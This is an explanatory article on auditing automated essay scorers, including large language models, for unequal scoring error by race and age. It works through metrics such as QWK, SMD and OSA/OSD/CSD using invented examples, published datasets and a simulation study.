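# Demographic bias in automated essay scoring: how audits compare scoring errors by race and age

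## How machines score essays and what an audit compares

Automated essay scoring uses software to mark essays, usually with the goal of matching the mark a trained human reader would give. Ellis Page and colleagues built the first such system, Project Essay Grader, in the 1960s (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*). Testing agencies now use later systems of this kind on school exams and language tests, and since about 2023 researchers have also used general-purpose large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, to mark essays. A fairness audit of any of these scorers tests whether the gap between the machine's mark and the human mark differs by the writer's race, age or some other group.

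Since December 2023, an automated engine has marked written answers on Texas's school tests, the STAAR, with humans reviewing a quarter of the scores. The state's education agency says marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Schools can ask for a human to mark an answer again, and *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests on the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up. These figures don't show how often the engine is wrong, because districts choose which answers to send back, and humans had given the original mark in 42% of the corrected cases. They also don't show whether one group of students lost more marks than another, which requires comparing machine and human marks group by group.

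Human readers mark the essays using a rubric, a written description of what an essay must do to earn each mark. According to WestEd's *Machines imitating humans scoring systems and the risk of bias*, high-stakes programmes start with carefully marked sample papers for each score point, train further readers on the rubric, give at least some papers to two readers, and mix in check papers to monitor the marking. An audit treats the resulting human score as its reference, though that score can be wrong. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, models each reader's mark as a true score plus random error caused by fatigue, misunderstanding and carelessness.

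### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest engines score essays using features of the text that programmers choose, from word count to signs of how coherent the argument is. A statistical model, often a regression, finds the feature weights that best reproduce human marks on a training set, and the engine applies those weights to new essays. Anyone with access to the weights can see roughly why an essay got a 3. Bulut and colleagues point out that these engines can be unfair because, in some groups, a feature may reflect something other than writing quality.

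Neural models form their own internal features instead of counting ones that developers picked by hand. Developers take a network such as BERT, already trained on a large body of text to learn general patterns of language, and adjust it on marked essays until its outputs come close to the human marks. Nobody can easily interpret the resulting features. Like the feature-based engines, these models usually need hundreds or thousands of human-marked essays, so they can also pick up the human readers' biases.

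A general language model can mark an essay without any such training set. It works from a model instruction, the text that sets out its task. For zero-shot scoring, Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, used an instruction containing the task instructions, the rating criteria, the essay, and a closing request for a mark on the original scale. For few-shot scoring, they added three human-marked essays, chosen at random from the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scoring range. The examples halved the average error of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 0.359 to 0.179 on a scale of 0 to 1, but left that of the older GPT-4 unchanged at 0.163.

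The categories overlap in practice. Developers also train language models on marked essays, and some of the best engines feed both hand-picked features and a neural network's output into one model.

### Scoring error, MAE and QWK on six essays

Take six invented essays marked from 1 to 6, three by writers in group A and three by writers in group B.

| Essay | Group | Human score | Machine score | Scoring error |
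|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Scoring error is the machine score minus the human score, so a negative value means the machine scored lower. Oketch and colleagues instead subtract the machine score from the human score, so a reader has to flip the signs of their results before comparing them with others. The six errors here average exactly 0.

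Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs: (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 0.67. On average, the machine score differs from the human score by two thirds of a point.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement expected by chance. It first squares each gap between marks, so large gaps count disproportionately. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives an example on this same 1–6 scale. If humans rate an essay 6, a machine score of 5 is a minor disagreement and a machine score of 1 is a severe one. QWK penalizes the second 25 times as heavily as the first.

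For the six essays, the squared errors add up to 4, an average of 0.67. (It equals the MAE only because no error here is larger than one point.) To get the chance figure, pair every human mark with every machine mark, regardless of which essay each belongs to. That makes 36 pairs, whose squared gaps add up to 136, an average of 3.78. Then:

QWK = 1 − 0.67 / 3.78 = 0.82

The textbook formula, QWK = 1 − Σ*wO* / Σ*wE*, gives the same number. For each combination of human and machine mark, *O* is the observed count, *E* is the count expected by chance, and *w* is the squared gap between the two marks divided by (*L* − 1)², where *L* is the number of marks on the scale. The divisor cancels out because it appears in both sums.

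A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, cites a common acceptance threshold of 0.70 for engines that work alongside human readers, so the invented machine passes comfortably.

Real scorers vary widely in how closely they agree with human marks. On ASAP, a public benchmark of student essays, Uto found that two human readers agreed with each other at an average QWK of 0.754, and a BERT model trained on marked essays reached 0.752 against the combined human mark. Language models that are prompted but not trained to score essays tend to do worse. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), GPT-4 averaged 0.415 with the rubric and 0.474 with marked examples, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 0.430 from a plain instruction. A language model trained for the task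 reached 0.803. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), another trained open-weight model reached 0.828 on essays from the TOEFL, an English test that universities use in admissions.

Much of the trouble with untrained language models seems to be that they mark too high or too low overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 of them mark practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 0–1000 scale. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) describes the same pattern in its title. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed best with human readers in that study, but their margins of error overlapped with those of the best open-weight models.

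QWK does fall when a machine ranks essays well but marks everyone down. Uto uses an approximation in which QWK equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by a factor that reaches 1 only when both sets of marks have the same mean and spread.

The approximation also helps in checking published figures, since it means QWK should not exceed the correlation. For GPT-4 with three examples, Oketch and colleagues report a QWK of 0.964 and a correlation of 0.553, which can hardly describe the same marks on a single scale. The most likely explanation is that the QWK pools tasks whose top marks run from 3 to 60, which would make the agreement look far better than it is. An MAE of 0.163, or about 0.8 of a point on a 1–6 scale, also suggests weaker agreement. Doewes and colleagues show how sensitive QWK is to range with an example in which two readers swap the marks 1 and 2 on a pair of essays and agree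 on a third. QWK is 0.50 if the third mark is a 3 and 0.78 if it is a 4. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, add that small datasets and lopsided mark distributions can also make QWK misleading.

### A group score gap is not differential error

Among the six essays, the human readers gave both groups the same three marks: 2, 4 and 5. The machine gave group A 3, 4 and 6, and group B 1, 4 and 4. It marked A up and B down, but the summary figures don't show this. The average error across all six essays is 0, the MAE is 0.67 within each group, and the QWK is high, at 0.82.

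This is differential error, a difference between groups in the average size or direction of scoring error. It's easy to confuse with a group score gap, which is a difference in average marks. The table below compares the six essays with another invented case in which the humans also mark group B lower.

| Average marks | Human, A | Human, B | Machine, A | Machine, B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
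| Humans and machine both mark B lower | 4.33 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the machine marks B lower (the six essays) | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 3.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

The machine's averages are identical in both rows, with a gap of 1.33 points. We need the human marks to see that the machine reproduced an existing gap in the top row and created one in the bottom row.

Testing specialists have long made a similar distinction for ordinary exam questions. They call a raw difference between groups "impact" and, as Bulut and colleagues explain, prefer to look for bias by comparing people of equal ability. An audit of an essay scorer uses the human score in place of ability. If the human readers were themselves unfair to group B, a machine that reproduced their scores exactly would still appear in the top row with zero error. The gap between groups in that row might come from unequal schooling,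 less practice in English, or prejudice among the readers, and we can't tell which by comparing machine scores with human ones.

The distinction matters when marks decide who gets into a course or university, or who earns a certificate. If the pass mark for the six essays is 5, the human readers pass essays 3 and 6, while the machine passes essay 3 and fails essay 6. The humans gave both essays a 5, and the two writers differ only in their group. The distinction also affects the remedy, because replacing the machine scorer would help the writer of essay 6 but would not change a gap already present in the human marks.

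A general adjustment to the marks won't necessarily help either. Sunkavalli found that calibrating the language models on human-marked essays cut the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10% in the worst case. That works when the marks are too low for everyone. In the six essays, the average error is already 0, and adding or subtracting a constant can't close the gap between the two groups' errors.

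QWK can miss differences between groups in real data too. In 2021 the US Department of Education ran a competition to score short written answers from a national reading test, and Bulut and colleagues tabulate the results for eight questions. On two of them, the competing teams averaged the same QWK, 0.79. But for pupils still learning English, the average difference between machine and human marks (the standardised mean difference, or SMD) was 0.19 standard deviations on one question and 0.04 on the other. Bulut and colleagues consider gaps approaching 0.2 large enough to investigate.

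QWK still matters to fairness, because very high agreement leaves little room for large errors of any kind. On the three questions where average agreement was 0.87 or higher, the gap for English learners stayed below 0.1. In a 2023 competition on scoring mathematics answers, where the top teams averaged above 0.93, no major demographic group showed a bias. Many essay scorers, however, have a QWK of around 0.8, which still leaves room for large errors.

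### The steps of an audit

Before a scoring engine goes into use, the US testing profession's code, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, calls for evidence that the engine does not introduce systematic bias against subgroups. An audit produces that evidence in six steps, and the study by Oketch and colleagues included all six.

1. **Collect essays.** They should resemble the ones the scorer will meet in use. Oketch and colleagues took the FCE corpus, 2,466 exam essays by learners of English.
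2. **Obtain human scores and group labels.** The corpus came with exam marks and some facts about the writers. The team split age into 25 and under against 26 and over, and race into Asian against non-Asian. Choices like these limit what an audit can find, since a two-way split on race cannot reveal a difference between, say, Black and white writers.
3. **Run the scorer.** Every essay should go through the same version with the same instruction. This matters more than it sounds: all five of the model upgrades that Sunkavalli tested changed how harshly the model marked, one of them by 133 points out of 1000.
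4. **Compute the errors.** The auditor subtracts the human score from the machine score for each essay and keeps the sign. MAE by group is worth having as well, because a machine can be fair to a group on average and still mark its essays more erratically.
5. **Test for differences.** Some gap between groups will turn up by luck in any sample. Oketch and colleagues used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which splits the variation in error among several factors, here the type of writing prompt (the task the writer answers), the writer's group and the scoring model.
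6. **Judge their size.** With enough essays, even a trivial difference will pass a statistical test, and with too few a serious one can fail it. Auditors therefore report the SMD, or the share of variation in error that group membership explains (the measures OSA, OSD and CSD). One large value is not conclusive either. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, found that candidates' language of use explained as much as 20% of the variation in squared error on one sample of essays. On a separate corpus the effect was absent.

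## The inputs: essays, human scores and labels of race and age

None of the public essay collections that auditors usually use includes a human score, race and age for every writer. The American collections include race but not age. The international ones include first language instead of race, and only some include age.

| Collection | Writers | Public human mark | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
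| FCE | About 1,240 learners of English, 2000–2001 | 0–40 per script | No | Age bracket |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 TOEFL candidates, 2006–2007 | Low, medium or high | No | No |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | US students, grades 6–12 | 1–6 | Yes | School grade only |
| ASAP 2.0 | US secondary students | 1–6 | Yes | No |
| ELLIPSE | US students still learning English, grades 8–12 | 1–5 | Yes | School grade only |

### Where the essays and marks come from

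The FCE writers came from around the world and sat the First Certificate, Cambridge's upper-intermediate English exam. Each did two writing tasks, so the 2,466 essays come from about 1,240 people. *A New Dataset and Method for Automatically Grading ESOL Texts* (Yannakoudakis, Briscoe and Medlock, 2011), which introduced the corpus, describes two clusters of ages, around 16–20 and 26–30. The marks had already been adjusted with a Rasch model, which estimates how harsh each examiner is and corrects for it.

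Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CLC FCE Dataset, version 1.1*, from May 2026, fills in missing scores and corrects inaccurate ones. Earlier audits, including the one by Oketch and colleagues, had only the older scores. Papers also disagree about the scale. Oketch and colleagues list a range of 0–40 for answers to some exam questions and 0–5 for others, while Yannakoudakis and colleagues give 1–40 for all of them. If an auditor rescales marks to run from 0 to 1 using the wrong top mark for a question, every scoring error calculated for that question will be wrong too. The new version puts each answer on a 0–20 scale, which should help prevent this.

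*TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) introduced the corpus of the same name, which has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. According to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, at least two trained readers marked each essay on a five-point scale, but the public corpus gives only three bands: low (1–2), medium (2.5–3.5) and high (4–5). An audit that uses these bands can miss scoring errors within a band. For example, if the readers gave a group of Korean and German speakers 3 each, a machine could give all the Koreans 2.5 and all the Germans 3.5, and the audit would find no error.

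PERSUADE is about ten times the size of FCE. In *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements*, Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2022) selected its roughly 26,000 essays from a pool of about 500,000, aiming for writers who resemble the US student population. The dataset lists the writer's gender and race for every essay, and economic disadvantage, English learner status and disability for most. They kept only essays of at least 150 words in which at least 75% of the words were correctly spelled American English. That probably removes more writing by English learners than by other students, and it certainly removes some of the weakest writing. An audit on PERSUADE therefore can't show how a machine scores very short or badly spelled essays, which it could plausibly get wrong.

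The 2022 release of PERSUADE had no overall scores. For PERSUADE 2.0, described in *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, readers scored the essays from 1 to 6 after training on a rubric from the SAT, the US college admissions test. Auditors then exclude some essays because other fields are incomplete. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) dropped every essay with incomplete demographic information, which left 20,626 essays and removed three of the 15 writing prompts entirely.

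ASAP 2.0 is a similar collection of about 25,000 essays in which students argue from source texts. It includes demographic data, which the original ASAP benchmark lacks (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025, *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*). The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a test on roughly 5,200 essays that the developers kept out of the public dataset. This matters because a language model's training data may include public essays, perhaps with their scores, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Cambridge has the same concern about FCE, and asks researchers to run language models locally or through services that don't keep the data.

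ELLIPSE covers only students their states had classed as English learners. For *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues had at least two readers mark each of 8,890 essays. They then removed 2,408, more than a quarter, because the marks fitted their statistical model of readers and essays poorly. The remaining 6,482 make a cleaner benchmark, but a real testing programme also has to mark essays like the ones removed.

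Testing companies also have private records. ACT, which runs another US admissions test, had about 14,000 hand-scored essays for training and checking its scoring engine, and it reports the writers' gender, Hispanic status and race (ACT, 2026). Outsiders can read the results but can't rerun the audit with changes such as a different grouping.

Age is harder to find than race. School corpora record grade level at best, and their writers are roughly 11 to 18, which is a narrow age range to study. ICNALE, a collection of about 10,000 speech and writing samples from learners in Asia, does include age. But Crossley, Tian and colleagues explain that its proficiency levels come from the students' results on other tests, so they can't replace a score for the essay. *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success* used more than 50,000 admissions essays with age and ethnicity attached, but nearly all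 the applicants were the same age, with a mean of 17.9 years and a standard deviation of 0.42. Audits by age therefore depend heavily on FCE, whose scripts are now about 25 years old.

### Who decides a writer's race

Admissions tests normally ask candidates their race on a registration form. Some candidates skip the question, and the answers depend on which options the form offers. ACT reports Hispanic status separately from race, while Yang and colleagues list Hispanic as one of six values of a single race field in PERSUADE. A Black Hispanic student could therefore count in both groups in ACT's data but in only one in PERSUADE.

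School records are a less direct source than the writer. The states supplied the English learner labels in ELLIPSE, and the race labels probably came from the same testing files. US schools usually get a child's race from the family, but staff may choose a category if the family leaves the question blank. The published data don't show which labels staff chose. However, school records cover nearly everyone, including students who would have skipped the question on a form.

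The third source is inference from something else, such as first language or country. Oketch and colleagues almost certainly got the race labels in their 2025 audit this way. FCE has no documented race field, although they describe race as one of the "available demographics in FCE" and split it into Asian and non-Asian. According to Yannakoudakis and colleagues, each script comes with the question prompts and the candidate's grades, native language and age. Cambridge's description of version 1.1 lists first language and age bracket.

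Two descriptions of the larger Cambridge Learner Corpus, from which FCE comes, don't mention a race label either. In 2001 Cambridge English's *Research Notes 6* described searching the corpus by exam, level, language, country and "other demographic variables", without naming them. Sketch Engine's *Open Cambridge Learner Corpus (Uncoded)*, a public subset of more than 10,000 answers, lists first language, nationality and age. So Cambridge supplied the language and age labels, presumably from candidates' entry forms, and the audit team supplied the race label. Oketch and colleagues don't explain how they assigned it. First language is by far the most likely basis, so it would be a mistake to read their finding of little bias as a finding about race as American schools record it.

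First language is a poor stand-in for race. A French speaker in Paris whose parents came from Vietnam would be counted as non-Asian, and it isn't obvious where a Turkish or Arabic speaker belongs. The choice of which languages count as Asian can change the results substantially. In TOEFL11, if "Asian" means speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 22% of Asian writers reached the high band, against 40% of everyone else. Adding speakers of Hindi and Telugu raises the Asian figure to 31% and lowers the other to 38%, which shrinks the gap from 18 points to 7. These are gaps in scores, but an audit of scoring error would face the same choice.

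Wrong labels also tend to hide differences. Suppose a machine's average error really differs by 0.3 points between Asian and non-Asian writers, and that one in five people in each labelled group belongs in the other. If the mislabelled writers are typical of their true groups, then:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − *p* − *q*) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.18

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of wrongly labelled people in the two groups. The audit would miss 40% of the difference.

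Auditors still have good reason to audit by first language, provided they report it as first language, because it affects people's grammar, word choice and ways of organising an argument when they write in English.

### What merging groups does

Auditors merge groups mainly because some are tiny. Fewer than 65 writers in ELLIPSE are of two or more races, and only 15 German speakers in TOEFL11 are in the low score band. A bigger group gives a more stable average, but that average can hide differences between the groups that were merged.

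In an invented audit, the machine scores 100 Hindi speakers 0.3 points too high on average and 100 Japanese speakers 0.3 points too low. The average error is 0 for the merged Asian group and also 0 for 200 non-Asian writers, so the audit finds no difference in error between Asian and non-Asian writers, even though the average errors for Hindi and Japanese speakers are 0.6 points apart. If the sample instead had 50 Hindi speakers and 150 Japanese speakers, the Asian average would be −0.15, and the same machine would appear biased against Asian writers.

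Merging racial groups can also hide scoring errors that affect a small group. Yang and colleagues merged the six race categories in PERSUADE into White and non-White, treating White students as the privileged group. This split can show whether automated scoring favors White students as a whole over everyone else. In ELLIPSE, however, the same split would put 515 Black writers in a non-White group of 6,011, of whom 4,625 are Hispanic. If a machine scored every Black writer 0.3 points too low and made no error on anyone else, the average error for the non-White group would be less than 0.03 points, which few people would consider a problem.

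The 2025 audit labels writers aged 25 and under "Young" and those aged 26 and over "Old". This cutoff falls between the two clusters of ages in FCE. The older cluster is 26–30, so the "Old" group is largely people in their late twenties, and its results are very weak evidence about candidates in their fifties. The "Young" group has a similar problem because it combines schoolchildren and graduates.

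As a precaution, auditors can compute errors for the original categories first, then merge categories if the groups are too small to test. Even rough figures for each subgroup would show whether two of them have errors in opposite directions.

### When the human marks are biased

So far we have assumed that the human scores are correct. Suppose instead that the readers score group B's essays 0.2 points too low, and that essays from groups A and B both deserve a 4 on average.

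| | Average mark, A | Average mark, B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 4.0 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Machine that copies the readers | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral machine | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +0.2 |

If prejudiced readers score group B's essays 0.2 points too low relative to group A's, a model that reproduces their scores will pass an audit that uses those scores as the standard. An unbiased model will appear to favour group B by 0.2 points, and adjusting it to remove that difference would reintroduce the readers' prejudice.

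If *M* is the machine's true bias towards group B relative to A, and *H* is the readers' bias, the audit measures *M* − *H*. In the table *H* is −0.2, so the copying machine gets −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0 and the neutral one gets 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2. A result of +0.2 could equally come from fair readers and a machine that is too generous to B. An auditor who has only the machine and human marks can't distinguish the two cases.

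The danger is greatest for engines that learn from human scores, because their developers train them to copy the readers. A language model given only instructions has less opportunity to learn a particular panel's habits, though it may have other biases.

A reader who knows or guesses a writer's race might score the essay differently because of it. The ELLIPSE readers had no background information about the writers, which removes the most obvious source of this bias, but an essay can still reveal a good deal about its author.

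A scorer could also react to the language itself, and might, for example, penalise features of African American English more harshly than the mistakes of someone learning English as a second language. Hiding the writer's name doesn't prevent this. Whether it counts as bias depends partly on what the exam is supposed to measure. A test of standard written English will penalise departures from it, but that doesn't explain why some departures should lose more marks than others.

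Corpus builders do take precautions. The ELLIPSE readers spent about 50 minutes on an online course about implicit bias, and the team assigned essays to them at random. The readers differed enough in severity for the analysis to sort the 26 of them into 13 levels, but random assignment meant that harsh readers scored a mixture of students. A Rasch model, like the one behind the FCE marks, can then correct for each reader's overall severity. It won't correct for a reader who is harsh only towards one group unless someone builds that possibility into the model.

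Having several expert readers mark each essay reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the readers share. If every reader marks group B 0.2 points too low, the average will be 0.2 points too low however many readers there are. Oketch and colleagues argue that multiple readers reduce the problems with human marks, but FCE isn't a strong example of this because the new release has multiple marks for only 97 scripts.

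Human scores can be biased even if their averages are similar across groups. In ELLIPSE, race explains less than 1% of the variation in human scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but if one group had written better essays, equal scores would be a sign of bias.

To check the original marks, an auditor needs evidence from outside them, such as a second set of marks from other people. Four senior examiners re-marked the 97 FCE scripts, and their marks correlated with the original ones at between 0.77 and 0.82. Re-marking helps show how consistent the marking is, but examiners with the same training may share the same prejudices.

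Another option is to compare essay marks with other test scores or later grades. Suppose the readers under-mark group B by 0.2 points. Among essays the readers gave a 4, those from group B then deserve about 4.2, and their writers should do slightly better than the group A writers on a separate test of English. If a neutral machine gives the group B essays 4.2, the test results would be evidence for the machine's scores over the readers'.

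Multiple-choice scores and later grades are also imperfect checks on human essay scores. A multiple-choice test measures something different from essay writing and may have its own biases. Later grades come from teachers who know their students, and they exist only for people who were admitted. Essay scores also depend partly on luck. Among writers who get a 4, those from a lower-scoring group are more likely to have had a good day, so they will tend to do worse on the next test even if the readers were perfectly fair. An auditor who ignored this could miss real under-marking of that group.

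A single dataset rarely contains everything needed for such a comparison. *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success* uses university records that come close, with essays, ethnicity, admissions test scores and grades for almost 26,000 students. But the study was about the words applicants used, and the essays have no human scores for comparison.

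## Measures of unequal scoring error

An auditor who has machine scores, human scores and group labels still has to choose how to compare the errors, and that choice can decide the verdict. The simplest measure is the difference in mean signed error. Write *S* for the machine's score and *H* for the human score, so that the scoring error is *S* − *H*:

difference in mean signed error = mean(*S* − *H*) in group A − mean(*S* − *H*) in group B

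In the six invented essays, the errors average +0.67 in group A and −0.67 in group B, a difference of 1.33 points. But errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out in its average. Suppose a machine marks half the essays in one group a point too high and the other half a point too low, and makes no mistakes in a second group. Both groups have a mean error of 0, even though half the writers in the first group got a lower mark from the machine than from the readers.

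The difference in mean absolute error picks this up, because it ignores the signs:

MAE difference = mean |*S* − *H*| in group A − mean |*S* − *H*| in group B

Here it is one point. For the six essays it is 0, because the machine's errors are the same size in both groups and differ only in direction.

### The standardised mean difference

Half a point is a lot on a 1–6 scale and next to nothing on a 0–40 scale. The SMD gets around this by dividing a group's mean error by a standard deviation:

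SMD for a group = (mean *S* − mean *H*) / *s*

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) suggests pooling the standard deviations of a group's human and machine scores, *s* = √((*s*_H² + *s*_S²) / 2), and investigating any group whose SMD is above 0.10 or below −0.10. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.15 as the usual limit for all writers together. Testing programmes also use the SMD. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists it with exact agreement and QWK.

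If human marks on a 1–6 scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, an SMD of −0.10 means an average loss of 0.12 points. The average loss would be slightly larger if a machine took one point off one essay in eight and scored the rest correctly. Whether this matters depends on the exam, and 0.10 is only a rule of thumb. In a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey decline to give a general threshold for their own measures. They would set one for each test, according to its stakes and how much the item counts.

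The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares a group's machine scores with its own human marks, so it doesn't directly compare two groups. Groups at +0.09 and −0.09 both pass, though they are 0.18 apart. If the auditor divides by each group's own spread, the same error in points also produces a larger SMD for a group whose marks are close together than for a more varied group.

Papers often use the same name for a second version of the SMD. In this version, the auditor converts the human scores to standard units using the mean and standard deviation of all human scores, converts the machine scores using those of all machine scores, and then subtracts. This removes any overall harshness, so a machine that marks everybody exactly one point too low gets an SMD of 0 for every group. It also stretches machine scores that are bunched together, which can change the result a great deal.

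### OSA, OSD and CSD

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) proposed three measures that cover any number of groups at once. Each is the *R*² of a regression, the share of the variation in some outcome that the regression explains.

- **Overall score accuracy (OSA)** is the *R*² from a regression of the squared error, (*S* − *H*)², on group.
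- **Overall score difference (OSD)** is the *R*² from a regression of the signed error, *S* − *H*, on group.
- **Conditional score difference (CSD)** takes two regressions of the signed error, one on the human score alone and one on the human score and group. CSD is the *R*² of the second minus the *R*² of the first.

Despite the name, a high OSA is bad because it means accuracy differs more between groups. All three measures are 0 when group membership explains nothing.

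The squared errors for the six essays add up to 4, which is also the total variation because the average error is 0. The group averages of ±0.67 account for 6 × 0.67² = 2.67 of it, so OSD is 2.67 / 4 = 0.67. OSA is 0 because the squared errors are the same in both groups. The human readers gave both groups a 2, a 4 and a 5, and the errors at each mark cancel out. The human score therefore explains none of the variation, and CSD is also 0.67.

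These measures are now fairly standard. ETS, which runs the TOEFL, includes them in RSMTool, free software for building and checking scoring engines. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) introduced RSMTool in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* uses all three measures as its fairness check for French exams, and Yang and colleagues report them with the MAE difference.

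The auditor also has to look at the regression's estimate for each group, because *R*² doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage. A more serious problem is that *R*² depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose a machine marks one group half a point too low on average and everyone else correctly on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group. If the group makes up half the sample, OSD is 0.11. If it makes up 2%, OSD is 0.01, which looks negligible even though the group's essays are still marked half a point too low on average. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) deals with uneven groups by giving essays from smaller groups more weight in the regressions.

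CSD can also mislead when the regression assumes a straight-line relationship between the machine's errors and the human scores. If the relationship is curved, groups with different score distributions can seem to differ in error at the same human score when they don't. Treating each human score as its own category avoids this, provided there are enough essays at each score.

### A simulation with known answers

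Real audits can't show which measure is right, because nobody knows beforehand whether the machine is biased. Loukina and colleagues therefore built automated scorers whose workings they knew. They used 26,710 spoken answers from 4,452 people who took an English test, 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Trained raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4, and the team treated those scores as correct.

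They then fitted four simple regressions to three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. None of the four used the speech itself:

- The **random scorer** had only a random number to work with, and its scores had no correlation with the human ones.
- The **low-noise scorer** had the human score plus a little random noise (standard deviation 0.2). The correlation was 0.97.
- The **high-noise scorer** had the human score plus more noise (standard deviation 0.5). The correlation was 0.83, which would be good for a real engine.
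- The **country scorer** had the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. The correlation was 0.44.

Only the country scorer had any information related to first language. A measure that detects group-based scoring should therefore flag it and clear the other three. This is what the SMDs looked like, in the version that converts both sets of scores to standard units first:

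| First language | Mean human score | Random | Low-noise | High-noise | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 2.63 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

The high-noise scorer fails for two groups. Its values are −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers, both past the 0.10 warning level, although it was given no information about the writers' languages. The rows are in order of human score, and they show that this happened because the higher human readers scored a group, the more it lost.

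To check this, Loukina and colleagues drew a subset of 2,700 answers in which all six groups had the same mix of human scores, with a mean of 2.9. In this subset, the SMDs all fell below 0.02 for the random, low-noise and high-noise scorers but stayed high for the country scorer.

The regression measures behaved differently again. In this table "n.s." means that first language had no statistically significant effect at the 1% level.

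| Scorer | OSA, real mix | OSD, real mix | CSD, real mix | OSA, equal mix | OSD, equal mix | CSD, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.020 | 0.189 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Low-noise | n.s. | 0.012 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| High-noise | 0.003 | 0.058 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Country | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 | 0.050 | 0.352 | 0.354 |

On the real mix of scores, OSD gives nearly the opposite of the right result. The country scorer, which ignores what people said and marks them by where they come from, has an OSD of 0.002, lower than the low-noise scorer's 0.012. Its regression fits each country's average score, so its errors nearly cancel out within each group, even though it gives excellent Japanese speakers poor marks and weak German speakers good ones. Its CSD is much higher, at 0.207, because CSD compares people with the same human score. In the subset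 where every group has the same human scores, the country scorer still gives German speakers higher marks than Japanese speakers, so its OSD rises to 0.352.

The SMD flagged the country scorer mostly because the scores were converted to standard units. The country scorer's marks are all close to the average, and the conversion spreads them out so much that the German speakers' marks end up far above their human scores. The original formula uses the raw difference in means and would probably have given the country scorer SMDs close to 0.

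### Score compression

The false alarm for German and Japanese speakers comes from score compression, a scorer's tendency to give too few very high and very low marks. Loukina and colleagues found that the high-noise scorer overmarked answers with a human score of 1 by 0.35 standard units and those with a 2 by 0.17, and undermarked those with a 3 by 0.05 and those with a 4 by 0.29. Human readers had given 41% of the German speakers' answers a 4, and 63% of the Japanese speakers' answers a 1 or a 2.

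Compression is what a developer should expect from a model trained to keep squared errors small. When the evidence about an essay is unreliable, an unusually good reading is partly luck, so the best guess lies somewhat closer to the average. If μ is the average human score over everyone, the machine's average score for essays with human score *H* is roughly:

*S* = μ + *b*(*H* − μ)

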